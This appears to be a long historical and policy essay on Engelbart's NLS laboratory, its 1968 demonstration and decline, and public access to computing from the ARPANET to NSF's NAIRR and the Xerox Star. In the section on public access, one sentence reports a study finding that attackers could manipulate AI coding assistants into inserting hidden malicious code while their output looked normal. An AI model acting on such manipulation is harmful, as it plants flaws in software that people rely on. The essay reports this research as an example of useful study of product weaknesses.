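Any improvement to NLS's editing therefore made NLS quicker to improve. Because the working commands came directly from the outlines, the staff hoped the outlines would also serve as accurate instructions for users.

### The Journal

The Journal did the same for the laboratory's discussions. Engelbart and his student David Evans wanted it to matter as much to a team working on computers as scientific journals did to researchers. The system gave each submitted message or document a permanent number, and nobody could change the entry afterwards. Later entries could link to it or to a single passage in it. In *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, Bardini and Friedewald (2002) reconstructed much of the laboratory's decline from these entries.

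The Augmentation Research Center (1974), or ARC, as Engelbart named the laboratory, recorded two consecutive items on November 7, 1974, that illustrate how it worked. Item 24436 is a letter sending information about ARC to an insurance company. Item 24437 is a staff member's suggestion for changing how the Journal delivered its items, with a reference to the exact passage in another file that it built on. Colleagues could read the suggestion in NLS and reply with another numbered item. If the programmers liked the suggestion, colleagues could receive later items in the new way.

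Barnes reports that the staff used about 30,000 numbers in five years, but a third of them were for paper documents they had catalogued. Bardini and Friedewald judge that the Journal worked well for exchanging half-formed ideas quickly and informally. They are less sure that it ever became the planning tool its designers intended.

Bootstrapping also required enough equipment, and Engelbart and English wanted everyone in the group to have a screen almost full time. But in a memo put online by the Computer History Museum (2017), a staff member called the situation disastrous. A colleague had come in at about 8:30 one evening, found fourteen people and no free screen, spent three hours on less important tasks and gone home. On another day, fourteen programmers had shared three screens all morning.

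### The 1968 demonstration

On December 9, 1968, Engelbart showed NLS to more than 1,000 people at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco. He sat at a console on the stage, and a rented projector showed his display on a 20-foot screen. The computer was about 30 miles away at SRI. Two leased microwave links carried the pictures via antennas on SRI's roof, a truck in the hills and the roof of the conference centre. English sat at the back of the hall, mixing the computer's output with camera footage. Barnes writes that the event used up most of Engelbart's grant money, so a failure would have left the project in serious trouble.

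In *1968 Demo*, Engelbart (1968) began with the equivalent of a blank sheet of paper, typed a few words and built up a file by copying them. He collapsed a long text into one-line headings and opened it again. The session outline in the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Doug's 1968 Demo* lists a map of the route from work to home whose labels were links. Engelbart also worked on a document with a colleague at SRI, whose face appeared on the screen while they talked.

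Some of this was staged. In *The Engelbart Hypothesis*, Landau and Clegg quote English's later explanation that the team had simulated the video conferencing, multiple windows and networking. The editing and the links were part of the system the staff used. A year after the audience saw this convincing picture of distant collaboration, Evans complained in his doctoral dissertation that NLS was still a "highly developed monologue support system" that gave people little help in working together.

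The audience gave Engelbart a standing ovation. Irby offered English his help afterwards and went to SRI the next week. The personnel department told him there were no openings, but he refused to leave until English came to see him, and he ended up working there for seven years. The demonstration persuaded the commercial computer industry less, which according to Barnes thought interactive computing was impractical. Engelbart had no product to sell to anyone who disagreed. He and English had designed the whole system around the needs of their own experiment.

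### The Network Information Center

The ARPANET gave Engelbart a chance to extend his work beyond his own staff. He recalled that when Taylor described the proposed network to him in 1966, he thought, "Why would anyone want to do that?" But in April 1967, at a meeting of ARPA's contractors in Ann Arbor, he volunteered to run the Network Information Center, which would collect documents about the network, keep them up to date and answer questions. His staff were unhappy to learn that he had signed them up.

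Engelbart saw the centre as the next step in the cycle. His own programmers had been the users of NLS so far, and the centre would extend it to computer professionals at other sites, whose skills were more varied. They would come for the documents and, he hoped, start writing and working together in NLS. But ARPA had given him no specific guidelines, and the other contractors gave conflicting answers when he asked what they wanted. Some saw little need for a centre, while others wanted it to take the lead in setting the network's conventions.

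Mail was the clearest failure. NLS could easily notify people who used the same computer, and Engelbart saw no need for programs that sent messages between computers because he expected everyone to log in to his. From 1971, people on the network had several simple mail programs that did much less than NLS, and they kept using them. Bardini and Friedewald say that NLS's mail and Journal never reached anyone outside ARC. That is probably an overstatement, because ARC later sold NLS as a service to other organisations, but the researchers Engelbart had hoped to win over did not adopt its mail or Journal.

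ARC had meanwhile lost some of the people who built NLS. English, the programmer Jeff Rulifson and others moved in 1970 and 1971 to Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, where the mouse became part of a simpler kind of system. Richard Watson, who had joined ARC more recently, went to a meeting of the network's designers and wrote in January 1972 that he had found "ARC and NIC were somewhat of a joke" there (NIC was the information centre). People kept asking him why he had gone to work at ARC.

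In October 1973 Watson explained what he thought had gone wrong. ARC's managers, himself included, had valued the centre for what it could contribute to their own research. The staff had to meet network users' needs with NLS and often came to think of those needs in NLS terms, so they sometimes misunderstood what people wanted. The centre's priorities often came second to the laboratory's. NLS was not designed for many of the centre's jobs, and researchers kept changing it. Watson also blamed ARPA, which had given little or no guidance for years and had no procedure for telling the centre when a new site joined the network. By then, two or three other groups were offering similar services.

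Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the centre, replied the same day. She wrote that colleagues regarded her staff as "a nuisance" or "system hogs" because they used so much of the shared computer. She wanted the laboratory to stop treating the centre as a foster child, since sharing resources and finding information over a network could be a new field of research. She was right, yet a laboratory devoted to helping people work with information needed the person running its library to point this out.

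### The staff groups of 1972

By the time Watson and Feinler wrote, Engelbart had tried to repair relations inside ARC. His theory gave him a reason to, since the way people worked together was part of the system he was trying to improve. In January 1972 he divided the staff into four groups, called PODs, each with a mix of ages, sexes, jobs and years of service. Everyone had to attend a meeting of at least two hours each week. The PODs were to represent the staff as people. Two other bodies, launched that spring, would organise the work and settle the laboratory's goals.

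The groups first talked about raising children, philosophies of life and what the public thought of hippies, then turned to the laboratory. People complained that nobody's role was clear, that Engelbart gave them too little say, and that he "goes off in a corner and hatches ideas". Some thought ARC was becoming a service business. After three months the groups could not agree on whether the experiment had worked. An outside consultant, Gus Matzorkis, found a largely unacknowledged clash of values, and wrote that the leader's relations with everyone else dominated ARC more than they did most workplaces. The experiment ended when the staff entered his report in the Journal in September.

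One group had also looked into Erhard Seminars Training, or EST, a commercial self-improvement course that critics considered abusive. Walter Bass, a member of the group, came back enthusiastic. Engelbart offered to pay half the fee for anyone on the staff who wanted to go, and he later sat on EST's board for a time. Bardini and Friedewald believe that the course split the staff and that Engelbart became the scapegoat.

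Their evidence for this is weaker than for the rest of their history, because the Journal has no entries on what happened next. They turn instead to a 1982 book that its author, the computer scientist Jacques Vallée, called a "composite, imaginary, fictionalized" account. They interpret it using a theory of persecution that René Girard developed from cases such as medieval plagues. Vallée stood by the story when Bardini interviewed him in 1996, and other staff members vividly remembered the episode. In *Bootstrapping*, a review of Bardini's book on Engelbart, Bernstein (2024) finds the reliance on a novel about real people "discomforting" but thinks the laboratory's electronic records reinforce it.

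The records support the complaints about Engelbart's leadership and the unclear goals, but they are much weaker evidence that EST broke up the laboratory. Some leading researchers at Xerox also took the course, and their laboratory flourished in those years. English and Rulifson had already left Engelbart's laboratory when the staff groups and EST began.

### The end of the laboratory

Bardini and Friedewald date the end of ARPA's funding to 1974. In the memoir that Irby introduced, Engelbart writes that ARPA and an Air Force research centre gave significant support until 1977, but that from 1974 more of the money went to applications that other organisations wanted, and his own line of research "virtually stopped". The two accounts fit if ARPA stopped funding his research in 1974 but kept buying services. Staff numbers support this reading. Engelbart remembered about 18 people in 1969 and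 about 45 in 1976, so ARC was larger after the research it existed for had almost ended.

After buying the laboratory in 1977, Tymshare renamed the system Augment. According to Christina Engelbart, the company then cut the group of users her father had carefully built up to try new ways of working and report what they learned. The aerospace company McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare in 1984. Augment's customers included the US Air Force, but the system ran on large computers, and Barnes writes that business shrank as personal computers spread.

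### Why it failed

Watson's explanation, that ARC could not do research and run a service on the same changing system, has the best support. He wrote it at the time, he had defended the project to outsiders, and he criticised a policy he had shared. Barnes adds that the system changed every six to eight months. That suited people who were experimenting with it, but somebody at another university who needed a document would have wanted it to work as it had the month before. Watson's account does not explain everything, since English and Rulifson left before the information centre went online in late 1971.

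Barnes suggests that the early departures happened because the staff had to invent the technology, learn new roles and methods as it changed, and observe themselves as experimental subjects, all at once. Psychologists and sociologists who came in to help found that people resisted learning the system and then resisted giving it up. Bootstrapping may therefore have worn out the people it depended on. Xerox was also offering a new laboratory and plenty of money, which would have tempted researchers even from a happier laboratory.

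Engelbart's leadership made things worse. He told Adams and Lowood (1987), in *Douglas Engelbart*, that while running a small company in 1957 he had realised he was "not very effective as a manager". Members of ARC also resented the lack of credit. Donald Wallace, a programmer, said that Engelbart might look like the lone inventor of things that many people had built. Engelbart later partly agreed, saying that his staff came up with many of the laboratory's famous firsts and sometimes had to explain them to him. But the laboratory also did its best work under him, so his weaknesses as a manager probably mattered more once it had outside users to satisfy.

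ARPA's vagueness had also helped at first, because a sponsor who asked few questions let Licklider's contractors pursue unusual ideas. But an information service needed its sponsor to specify its purpose, its budget and who would tell it about new users.

The usual explanation for why NLS lost to simpler systems is that it was difficult to use, and this is partly right. *NLS Teleconferencing Features* (Engelbart, 1975) described NLS as an environment in which a knowledge worker could do "all of his central, everyday work". People who only wanted to send a message had no reason to learn a whole working environment. Ease of use cannot be the only reason, however, since the rival mail programs could also reach people on other computers.

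ARC tried to make NLS easier to learn. *Knowledge Workshop Development* (1976), a report on the system's last years at SRI, lists a training programme, revised commands, on-screen help, and an effort to place NLS experts inside customers' organisations. These steps came after most of the network's researchers had settled on other tools.

### Engelbart's own view

Engelbart was not sure what caused the "great collapse", as he called it. In his memoir he counts seven parties with a stake in ARC, including himself, his staff, SRI's managers, the sponsors and the paying clients, and suspects that they had very different ideas of what it was for. SRI expected small groups of researchers to form and dissolve around projects, an arrangement he compares to a farmers' market. ARC wanted to spend decades developing one system. He thought this no stranger than paying for an observatory or a particle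 accelerator, but he concluded that he could not blame the market for refusing something it was not ready for. That left only himself to blame, "that guy at the head of the list".

In his 2000 Stanford seminar *Bootstrapping in your organization and community*, Engelbart still defended tools that were hard to learn. He drew a curve showing that when people adopt a powerful new system, their productivity falls while they learn it and then climbs past its old level. He complained that the computer industry preferred whatever was easy to learn, and that buyers rarely asked how much more they could do with something harder. This is a fair point about a tool that somebody will use all day for years, but it is less persuasive for occasional users, who may never make up the time they spend learning.

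Engelbart also regretted that when his system became a business, the research meant to keep improving it "kind of got lost", and the product continued without that research.

### Networked improvement communities

Engelbart's remedy was to spread the cycle across many organisations. He and his daughter Christina incorporated the Bootstrap Institute in 1988, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Our History*, to give companies and public bodies neutral ground to work together. He called such groups networked improvement communities. Their members would try out new tools and working methods on their own jobs, compare results, and use what they learned to get better at making improvements.

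The idea addresses two of ARC's problems. People who use a system for real work would help to choose what to build, and no single laboratory would have to invent, test and support everything. In the seminar, Engelbart argued that large organisations that buy software should invest in working out what they will need years ahead. Otherwise, he said, companies would go on selling them what they already knew how to ask for.

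He had trouble raising the money. The institute lived mainly on government contracts, sponsors, workshops and consulting. The Doug Engelbart Institute, as it has been called since 2008, now presents the strategy as suitable for anything from a small team to an international programme. It says Engelbart's laboratory produced more breakthroughs than "perhaps any such lab before or since", but offers no comparison to support this. ARC did produce a remarkable number of inventions for its size. That shows bootstrapping can work for a talented group of programmers, but not whether a community of hospitals or schools would get similar results.

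### AI companies that use their own models

AI companies now run a cycle much like Engelbart's, with models that write software. AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, so its current models help to build the next ones. But in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

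A company can hand over most of its coding to AI without moving much faster, because writing code is only one step in building a model. If coding took a fifth of a project's time and AI cut that to nothing, the project would still take four-fifths as long as before.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was more positive a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true if the effect grew during the autumn, or if AI helped the company release models sooner without yet raising the long-run rate of progress. The October report is the better evidence for the period it covers, because it came with measurements.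 But an index of overall progress cannot separate AI's help from the effect of buying more computers. Engelbart ran into the same difficulty in 1962, when he asked for just enough formal method to know when an improvement had happened and which of two innovations was worth more.

Engelbart meant his cycle to improve people as well as machines, by changing people's methods, language and training along with their tools. An AI company can gain speed even if its programmers learn nothing, if the model does more of the work. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces two views of AI to the 1960s, Licklider's view of it as a colleague and Engelbart's view of it as a tool. This contrast is too sharp, because Licklider gave the computer a secondary role, and Engelbart's report includes an imaginary helper who carries out complex routines alone and hands back any step that needs a larger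 view. Many people now use coding systems in much the same way.

The greater difference is between programmers and everyone else. Engelbart chose programmers because a computer could easily handle their material and because a program either works or does not. Few other jobs have these advantages. A parent who asks a chatbot whether a child's fever is serious cannot test the answer as a programmer tests code. An engineer at an AI company is also more likely to recognise a bad answer, and may know the person who can fix the model.

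Tong's review gives some evidence that results depend on the task. Teams of people and AI tended to do worse than AI alone at making judgements or decisions, while working together helped in creating content and formulating problems. A company that finds its model useful for writing software has therefore learned little about how well it will help a nurse decide which patient to see first. Engelbart's 1962 plan gave that question to a separate group, with its own staff to study the users. ARC only partly made this separation in 1973, when Engelbart put development under Watson and operations and customer support under another manager. Both sides still depended on a system that the researchers kept changing.

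## Public access to scarce computers

Engelbart's fourteen programmers once had to share three screens, but most people who wanted an interactive computer in the 1960s had no access to one. Time-sharing let more people use one machine, but someone still had to buy it and decide who could log in. With shared public access, a public body pays for a scarce computer or network and lets outsiders use it for free or at low cost, under published rules about who qualifies and for what purpose.

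A free commercial service can look much the same to the user, but the company sets the terms and can change or withdraw the service when it stops helping the business. Open publication differs from both because it gives people a copy to keep. Researchers at Berkeley gave away the source code of Ingres, an early database system, and the National Research Council credits them with speeding up the spread of the technology. Any number of people can copy a program, though each needs a computer to run it. Supercomputer time is limited, so the owner has to choose among applicants.

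### Privilege or right

Licklider and Taylor (1968) wrote *The Computer as a Communication Device* while Taylor headed ARPA's computing office, and in it they asked who should get to use networked computers. They predicted that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. Their evidence was a project meeting that Engelbart had run, where participants sat around six monitors, took turns controlling a pointer with mice, and called up the files behind each talk. Licklider and Taylor judged that the group did a week's work in two days. The meeting was a weak test of communication at a distance, since everyone was in the same room and had stored their work in the system beforehand.

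At the time there were perhaps half a dozen communities built around a shared interactive computer. Those at the System Development Corporation, Berkeley and MIT had together served about 1,000 people for several years, and a large machine could typically handle 20 to 30 users at once. Members of one community could not use another's programs and data, so ARPA and its contractors were planning to connect 14 computers of different kinds to make this possible.

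Licklider and Taylor expected readers to ask who could afford online computing, so they estimated its hourly cost. Their first estimate assumed that each person used a console and personal files for 160 hours a month. Their second assumed 40 hours, which made the console and files four times as expensive per hour.

| Cost per user per hour | 160 hours a month | 40 hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Console | $1.00 | $4.00 |
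| Share of a processor | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Storage | $0.70 | $2.80 |
| Transmission | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Software support | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $10.70 | $15.80 |

They rounded the second total to $16 and compared it with a day trip from Boston to Washington. The fares came to about $64, and four hours of travel at $16 an hour added $64, so the trip cost $16 for each of eight hours of work in Washington. They expected the price of processing to fall by at least half every two years, from $5 an hour to less than 65 cents in six years. Long-distance lines worried them more, because line prices were falling slowly and would soon make up most of the bill. Consoles were also a problem, because nobody would mass-produce them without a mass market, which could not form until consoles were cheap.

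These comparisons apply to a professional whose time is worth $16 an hour, or about $32,000 a year, which was far above ordinary pay in 1968. Near the end of the essay, Licklider and Taylor wrote that the effect on society as a whole would depend mainly on whether being online would be "a privilege or a right". They warned that the network might widen differences in intellectual opportunity if only a favoured group could use it.

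Licklider and Taylor did not say who should pay to make being online a right. They promised the chance to find a calling online to everyone "who can afford a console". They seem to have relied mostly on falling prices to widen access, because they expected the technology to become affordable before many people were ready for it.

They also described OLIVER, a program that would act for its owner on the network. It would take notes, know the owner's friends and priorities, and handle small matters. That is closer to an AI assistant than to anything the internet offered in its first decades, so their question applies quite directly to AI now.

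### From the ARPANET to the public internet

ARPA built the ARPANET for its own contractors, and most universities without an ARPA contract could not join. In the early 1980s NSF helped start CSNET, a network for computer science departments that the ARPANET had left out. Later in the decade NSF built a larger network, NSFNET, so that scientists in any field could reach the supercomputer centres it funded. NSFNET's central backbone joined regional networks, which connected individual campuses.

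In 1987, Guy Almes was building one of the regional networks at Rice University. In *History from 1960s to 2025 (role of NCAR and other labs)*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, Almes (2025) remembers relying on a badly congested ARPANET line that carried 56,000 bits a second. NSF had promised a backbone with lines about 27 times as fast, and in the meantime it gave Rice an extra connection to a prototype. That connection ran to the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. Atmospheric scientists had been pooling data and computing since 1960, before computer networks were in prospect, so Almes thinks histories of the internet, which usually credit the engineers, should say more about researchers who already needed to share resources. This is one participant's recollection, and Almes asks the list for a fuller account, but it fits the order in which the network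 grew.

NSF restricted its backbone to research and education because taxpayers were paying for it. Companies that wanted to carry business traffic therefore had to build their own networks, and these commercial carriers took over the traffic when NSF closed the backbone in the mid-1990s.

By then the public had a reason to connect. In the early 1990s programmers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an NSF-funded centre at the University of Illinois, wrote Mosaic, a free web browser that ran on ordinary personal computers and showed pictures and text on the same page. Some of them went on to Netscape, which the National Research Council lists among companies that commercialised technology developed under federal contracts. Companies selling personal computers for other purposes had already solved the console problem.

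ARPA planned for its contractors to share computers. NSF planned to bring in more researchers and, later, the handover to companies. No agency set out in the 1960s or 1970s to build a mass medium, and NSF did not fund a supercomputer centre to get a consumer browser. Licklider and Taylor had imagined a public network in 1968, but ARPA's project was only to join 14 computers.

The National Research Council considers the users one of the main things public money paid for. The ARPANET's early users formed a critical mass who shared standards and spread them, which gave the Internet Protocol a lead over rival ways of sending data in packets. The council adds that private firms had to spend heavily on development, manufacturing and marketing before federally funded research reached the market.

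### The National AI Research Resource

NSF is again sharing scarce computers with researchers, this time for AI. It launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024, with other federal agencies and with companies that donate computing time and software. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is making it permanent. On September 1 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the programme with a centre in Texas. According to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, the new operations centre will coordinate the providers, build a single website for requests, and support users. The $35 million pays for the operations centre, and the computers come from other budgets and from donors.

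The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, nonprofits, federal, state, local and tribal agencies, and small businesses with federal grants as eligible institutions. Applicants must work in the United States. NAIRR considers only requests sent from an institutional email address, not from personal accounts such as Gmail.

Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a set of slides for applicants, explain the rest of the process:

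1. The researcher writes a proposal of less than three pages that shows how much computing the project needs and why. The project must involve AI.
2. At least two reviewers judge it, in rounds held roughly once a month.
3. A committee that includes someone from every provider matches the approved projects to machines. It may change the amount.
4. The researcher hears within three months and needs one to three more weeks to get set up.
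5. The team uses its allocation within 12 months and makes its results openly available.

Teachers can apply too. One sample request is for a class of 150 students who each need a large AI chip for 10 hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 hours in all. People who have never used such a machine can apply for a smaller three-month award, which reviewers decide on within two weeks.

The programme has grown quickly. It began with 35 projects in May 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Katie Antypas, then head of the NSF office responsible, reported in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) that it had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. By September 2026 it had served about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states. The 2025 figures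 do not give a rejection rate, because some proposals were probably still under review. They also leave out researchers who needed far more computing than NAIRR could give them and did not apply.

That limit is low by industry standards. The slides for applicants list about 1,360 Nvidia H100 or similar chips on publicly funded machines in January 2026, along with older chips. In an earlier estimate, *The NAIRR Pilot*, the Georgetown University research centre CSET counted 29,000 graphics chips. Because most were old or slow, CSET put their combined power at that of roughly 5,000 H100s. It estimated that all the computing allocated to AI projects came to about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is about a third of the 10<sup>25</sup> training operations above which the European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a single general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

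NAIRR therefore cannot equip universities to compete at the frontier, but most applicants are not trying to. Government Technology describes a researcher at Middle Tennessee State University who is training humanoid robots for farm work on about 12,000 processed videos. The campus did not have enough computing power, so NAIRR gave the project time at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. Another group cut the training time for a model used in epilepsy diagnosis from a few weeks to a few days.

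Donations from companies make NAIRR larger but less dependable. Antypas called the partnership with companies very advantageous because it offered a richer array of resources than public money alone. In January 2026, however, three of the six cloud providers on the applicants' list, Nvidia, Amazon and Google, were marked as "on pause", and the slides give no reason. Because the donations are voluntary, companies can withdraw this part of a public programme, just as they can withdraw a free commercial service.

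NSF is also expanding the public supply of computing. In August 2026 it announced $100 million for state and regional hubs, which NSF says will widen access to computing and data. In October Georgia Tech (2026) opened Nexus, an NSF-supported supercomputer built with the University of Illinois for researchers across the country. These additions may not be enough. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* finds that the number of researchers who need shared computing and the cost of the hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

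### The Genesis Mission and the $5 billion

A researcher with funding from elsewhere can ask NAIRR for computing time alone. In the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme for science, computing comes with a research award. Winning teams can use computers at the national laboratories, and AI models and software from the programme's company partners. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The Energy Department called the response the largest in its history but did not give the number of applications, so outsiders cannot work out how many it rejected.

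The programme's stated goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, and Darío Gil, who leads it, told Zhang of an "Internet of Science". In October the department added $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship programme, according to Graham. But the department still grants access according to its priorities. A historian or sociologist with a good use for a large model would probably do better with NAIRR, which accepts projects from any academic field if they involve AI.

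The largest sum is the $5 billion that the White House pledged for AI in science on July 22, 2026. Kratsios told a House committee that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. It is for research awards, specialised datasets and research facilities, so only part of it will buy computing. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that Kratsios also said total federal research funding would fall in 2027, and that committee members asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that had been held up. For many researchers, the pledge may move money from other subjects to AI.

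The administration has also proposed a rule that would give political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, the final say over which research proposals get federal grants. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios said the change was needed because fewer applicants were proposing bold ideas, and that NSF awards would still be based on merit. The rule might not apply to NAIRR's reviewers, who judge requests for computing rather than grant proposals. But many NAIRR applicants pay their staff from federal grants, and without staff they could not use the computing time.

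### Public computers and models in other countries

Britain's equivalent of NAIRR is the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for universities, companies and public bodies. Its eligibility rules are somewhat broader than those of NAIRR, which admits small businesses only if they hold federal grants. The government put £250 million into the first stage, which consists of the Dawn machine at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that the government has since promised more than £1 billion to make the resource twenty times larger by 2030.

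Switzerland's two federal technology universities and its national supercomputing centre trained a language model called Apertus on a public supercomputer. In 2025 they released it for anyone to download and published the training methods, which most AI companies keep secret. People outside research can use Apertus without a proposal or an institutional address, though they need a capable computer or a service that runs the model.

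Few communities could do the same. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) argue that people should treat AI models as shared systems, and that those affected should have a say in how the systems are built. But they concede that training the largest models costs more than a billion dollars, a barrier no community process can realistically overcome. They focus on existing models that people adapt for a school, a farm or a workplace. As an example of large-scale participation, they cite a project in which contributors without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages.

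### The case for public access when chatbots are free

Chatbot companies already reach more than a billion people, but supporters of government-funded access can point to work that chat apps do not allow. An app shows its user an answer but not how the model arrived at it. *NAIRR at 2 years*, an NSF progress report from spring 2026, includes a system at Northeastern University that will let researchers examine the internal computations of large models. Another team, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, found that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. A third is training a model on more than 134 million captioned images to identify crop pests. An AI company might eventually do any of this work, but it has little reason to publicise its own product's weaknesses.

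NAIRR's own rules support the objection that public access serves researchers and not ordinary users. A nurse who wants a better assistant at home, or a shopkeeper without a federal grant, cannot apply. The 6,000 students in the progress report are a useful number for training specialists, but very few compared with the number of people who use chatbots. The Genesis Mission is even narrower.

The internet also started with a few hundred researchers and then a few thousand before it reached the public, but it is only a partial precedent for NAIRR. Every new site made the ARPANET more useful to the sites already on it, and its technical standards remained after the public money stopped. Computing time does not build up like that. Once a team has used its 3,000 hours, what remains is a paper, perhaps a model, and some people who know more than before. NAIRR requires teams to publish their results,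 which keeps some of that value in public hands. Also, companies were not offering the public anything like the internet in 1980, whereas anyone can open a chatbot today.

A better reply is that researchers can find faults in products that everyone else uses. The coding assistant study is the clearest example, because people who have never heard of NAIRR run software that such tools helped to write. But somebody has to act on the findings, and NSF's progress report, which describes projects and counts participants, does not record whether any company fixed a product because of them. It is also awkward to rely on AI companies to supply models for research that might embarrass them. Anthropic and OpenAI both provide models through NAIRR, and company representatives sit on the committee that matches projects to resources. Applicants who request only government-funded machines can have their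 proposals hidden from the companies. This is a sensible protection, but it does not help researchers who need the companies' models.

Supporters can also answer that governments could offer the public a model directly, as Switzerland has. Most people would have little reason to switch, because a public model trained on a fraction of a company's budget will usually be worse than a free chatbot. A public model makes more sense for a hospital that cannot send records to an outside company, for speakers of a language that brings companies little revenue, or for a school that needs the same model to be available in five years. Those users might accept a less capable model in exchange for control over it.

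A government could also give the public access to the best commercial models, which usually cost money. It could pay for subscriptions in libraries and schools, much as public libraries buy books to lend. This would come closest to treating access as a right in Licklider and Taylor's sense. NAIRR and the Genesis Mission both buy or borrow computing for research, but neither does this for the general public.

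## Products, training and on-site help for ordinary users

A person who can log in to a computer or open a free chatbot still has to work out which jobs it can do, how to ask for them and when to distrust the result. Somebody has to fit a new technology to people's work, and the three main routes to everyday use differ in who does this. A manufacturer can do it once, by selling a product simple enough for people to use without help. Training teaches users to do it themselves. With on-site help, specialists do it at a workplace alongside the people there.

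A product is expensive to design, but each extra customer adds little cost. Training takes up the users' time. On-site help costs almost as much for the hundredth customer as for the first, so companies that sell it have good reason to start with customers who can pay a lot. Engelbart relied heavily on training, while Xerox and Apple tried to sell products that needed very little of it.

### What Xerox and Apple left out

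Staff who left Engelbart's laboratory for Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) took his mouse and five-key keyset with them. *A USB interface to the "Mother of All Demos" keyset* (2025), an engineer's account of connecting one of these keysets to a modern computer, describes the version on Xerox's Alto as almost identical to Engelbart's. The Alto, which first ran in 1973, also had a three-button mouse and a screen that could show pictures as well as text. Xerox built about 2,000 Altos, mostly for its own staff and for universities. Few of the Xerox programmers who used Altos learned the keyset, because they didn't want to spend the time it took.

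In April 1981 Xerox began selling the Star, an office computer based on the same research. In *The Xerox "Star"* (1989), Johnson, Roberts and colleagues explain the choices they and the other designers made. The designers, who included Charles Irby, formerly of Engelbart's laboratory, assumed that their customers wanted to get their work done and had no interest in computers. They also expected people to use the machine only occasionally, whereas Engelbart's staff had spent their working days on NLS. The Star therefore had to be easy to learn and remember.

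To delete something on the Star, a user pointed to it and pressed the Delete key, rather than typing a command as in NLS. The same key worked on words, drawings and whole documents. Six such general commands covered most jobs. There was no separate print command, because people printed a document by copying it onto a picture of a printer. The designers had noticed a Xerox secretary who could not keep track of files with names such as memo, memo1 and memo071479. The Star showed files as small pictures on a "desktop", so people could find them by where they had put them.

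Xerox dropped the keyset from the Star and reduced the mouse from three buttons to two. When the designers watched people edit text, they found that a one-button mouse ended the confusion over which button to press but caused too many selection mistakes. Apple chose one button anyway. According to the design podcast 99% Invisible, Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs saw the mouse and keyset at PARC in 1979 and thought the combination far too complex. Apple never considered a keyset for its early personal computers. Neither the Star nor the first Macintosh kept NLS's links between paragraphs or its shared Journal.

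The machines also differed greatly in price:

| Machine | Introduced | Price | Number made or sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox Alto | 1973 | About $32,000, though Xerox hardly sold it | About 2,000 |
| Xerox Star | 1981 | $16,595, and $9,995 for a basic system by late 1984 | Disputed |
| Apple Lisa | 1983 | $9,995 | Estimates run from 10,000 to 60,000 |
| Apple Macintosh | 1984 | $2,495 | More than 50,000 in its first 100 days |

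Sales figures for the Star are unreliable. The DigiBarn Computer Museum puts shipments in the tens of thousands. Danish (1984) wrote in *A Tribute to Apple's STAR Marketing*, an article in a Macintosh club magazine, that sales of more than 10,000 would be surprising. Both could be right if Xerox kept selling the machine after 1984, but Danish was guessing, and was writing for Apple enthusiasts.

Danish better explains why the Star sold badly. Its laser printer cost $38,000, and an office that bought ten basic Stars and one printer in 1984 would have paid about $13,800 a desk, more than five times the Macintosh's original price. Apple's Lisa, which cost nearly as much as the Star, had struggled too. Xerox also kept the system closed, so other companies could not write programs for it. Danish thought this wasted the Star's main strength, which was that its programs all worked in the same way.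 That consistency lets people learn a new program quickly, which makes it worth buying software they will use only occasionally.

Ease of use was not enough to bring the Star into homes and small businesses. The Macintosh cost less and ran other companies' software, but it left out the network that let Star users share files and printers. Customers who wanted to share them had to wait or buy networking separately. Companies that turn a research system into a product often keep the parts a stranger can learn in an afternoon and leave out parts that would reward weeks of practice.

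### The county agent

In 1887 the US Congress began paying for experiment stations at the states' agricultural colleges, where scientists tested seeds, soils and feeds. The stations published bulletins, but many farmers never saw them or doubted that results from a scientist's plot would apply to their own fields.

Seaman Knapp, an agricultural official, found a way around these doubts in Terrell, Texas, in 1903. Local businessmen put up money to cover any loss, and a farmer tried the recommended methods on part of his own land. He made a profit, and his neighbours could see the results from the road. The Department of Agriculture then hired agents to set up similar demonstrations across the South, where the boll weevil was ruining the cotton crop.

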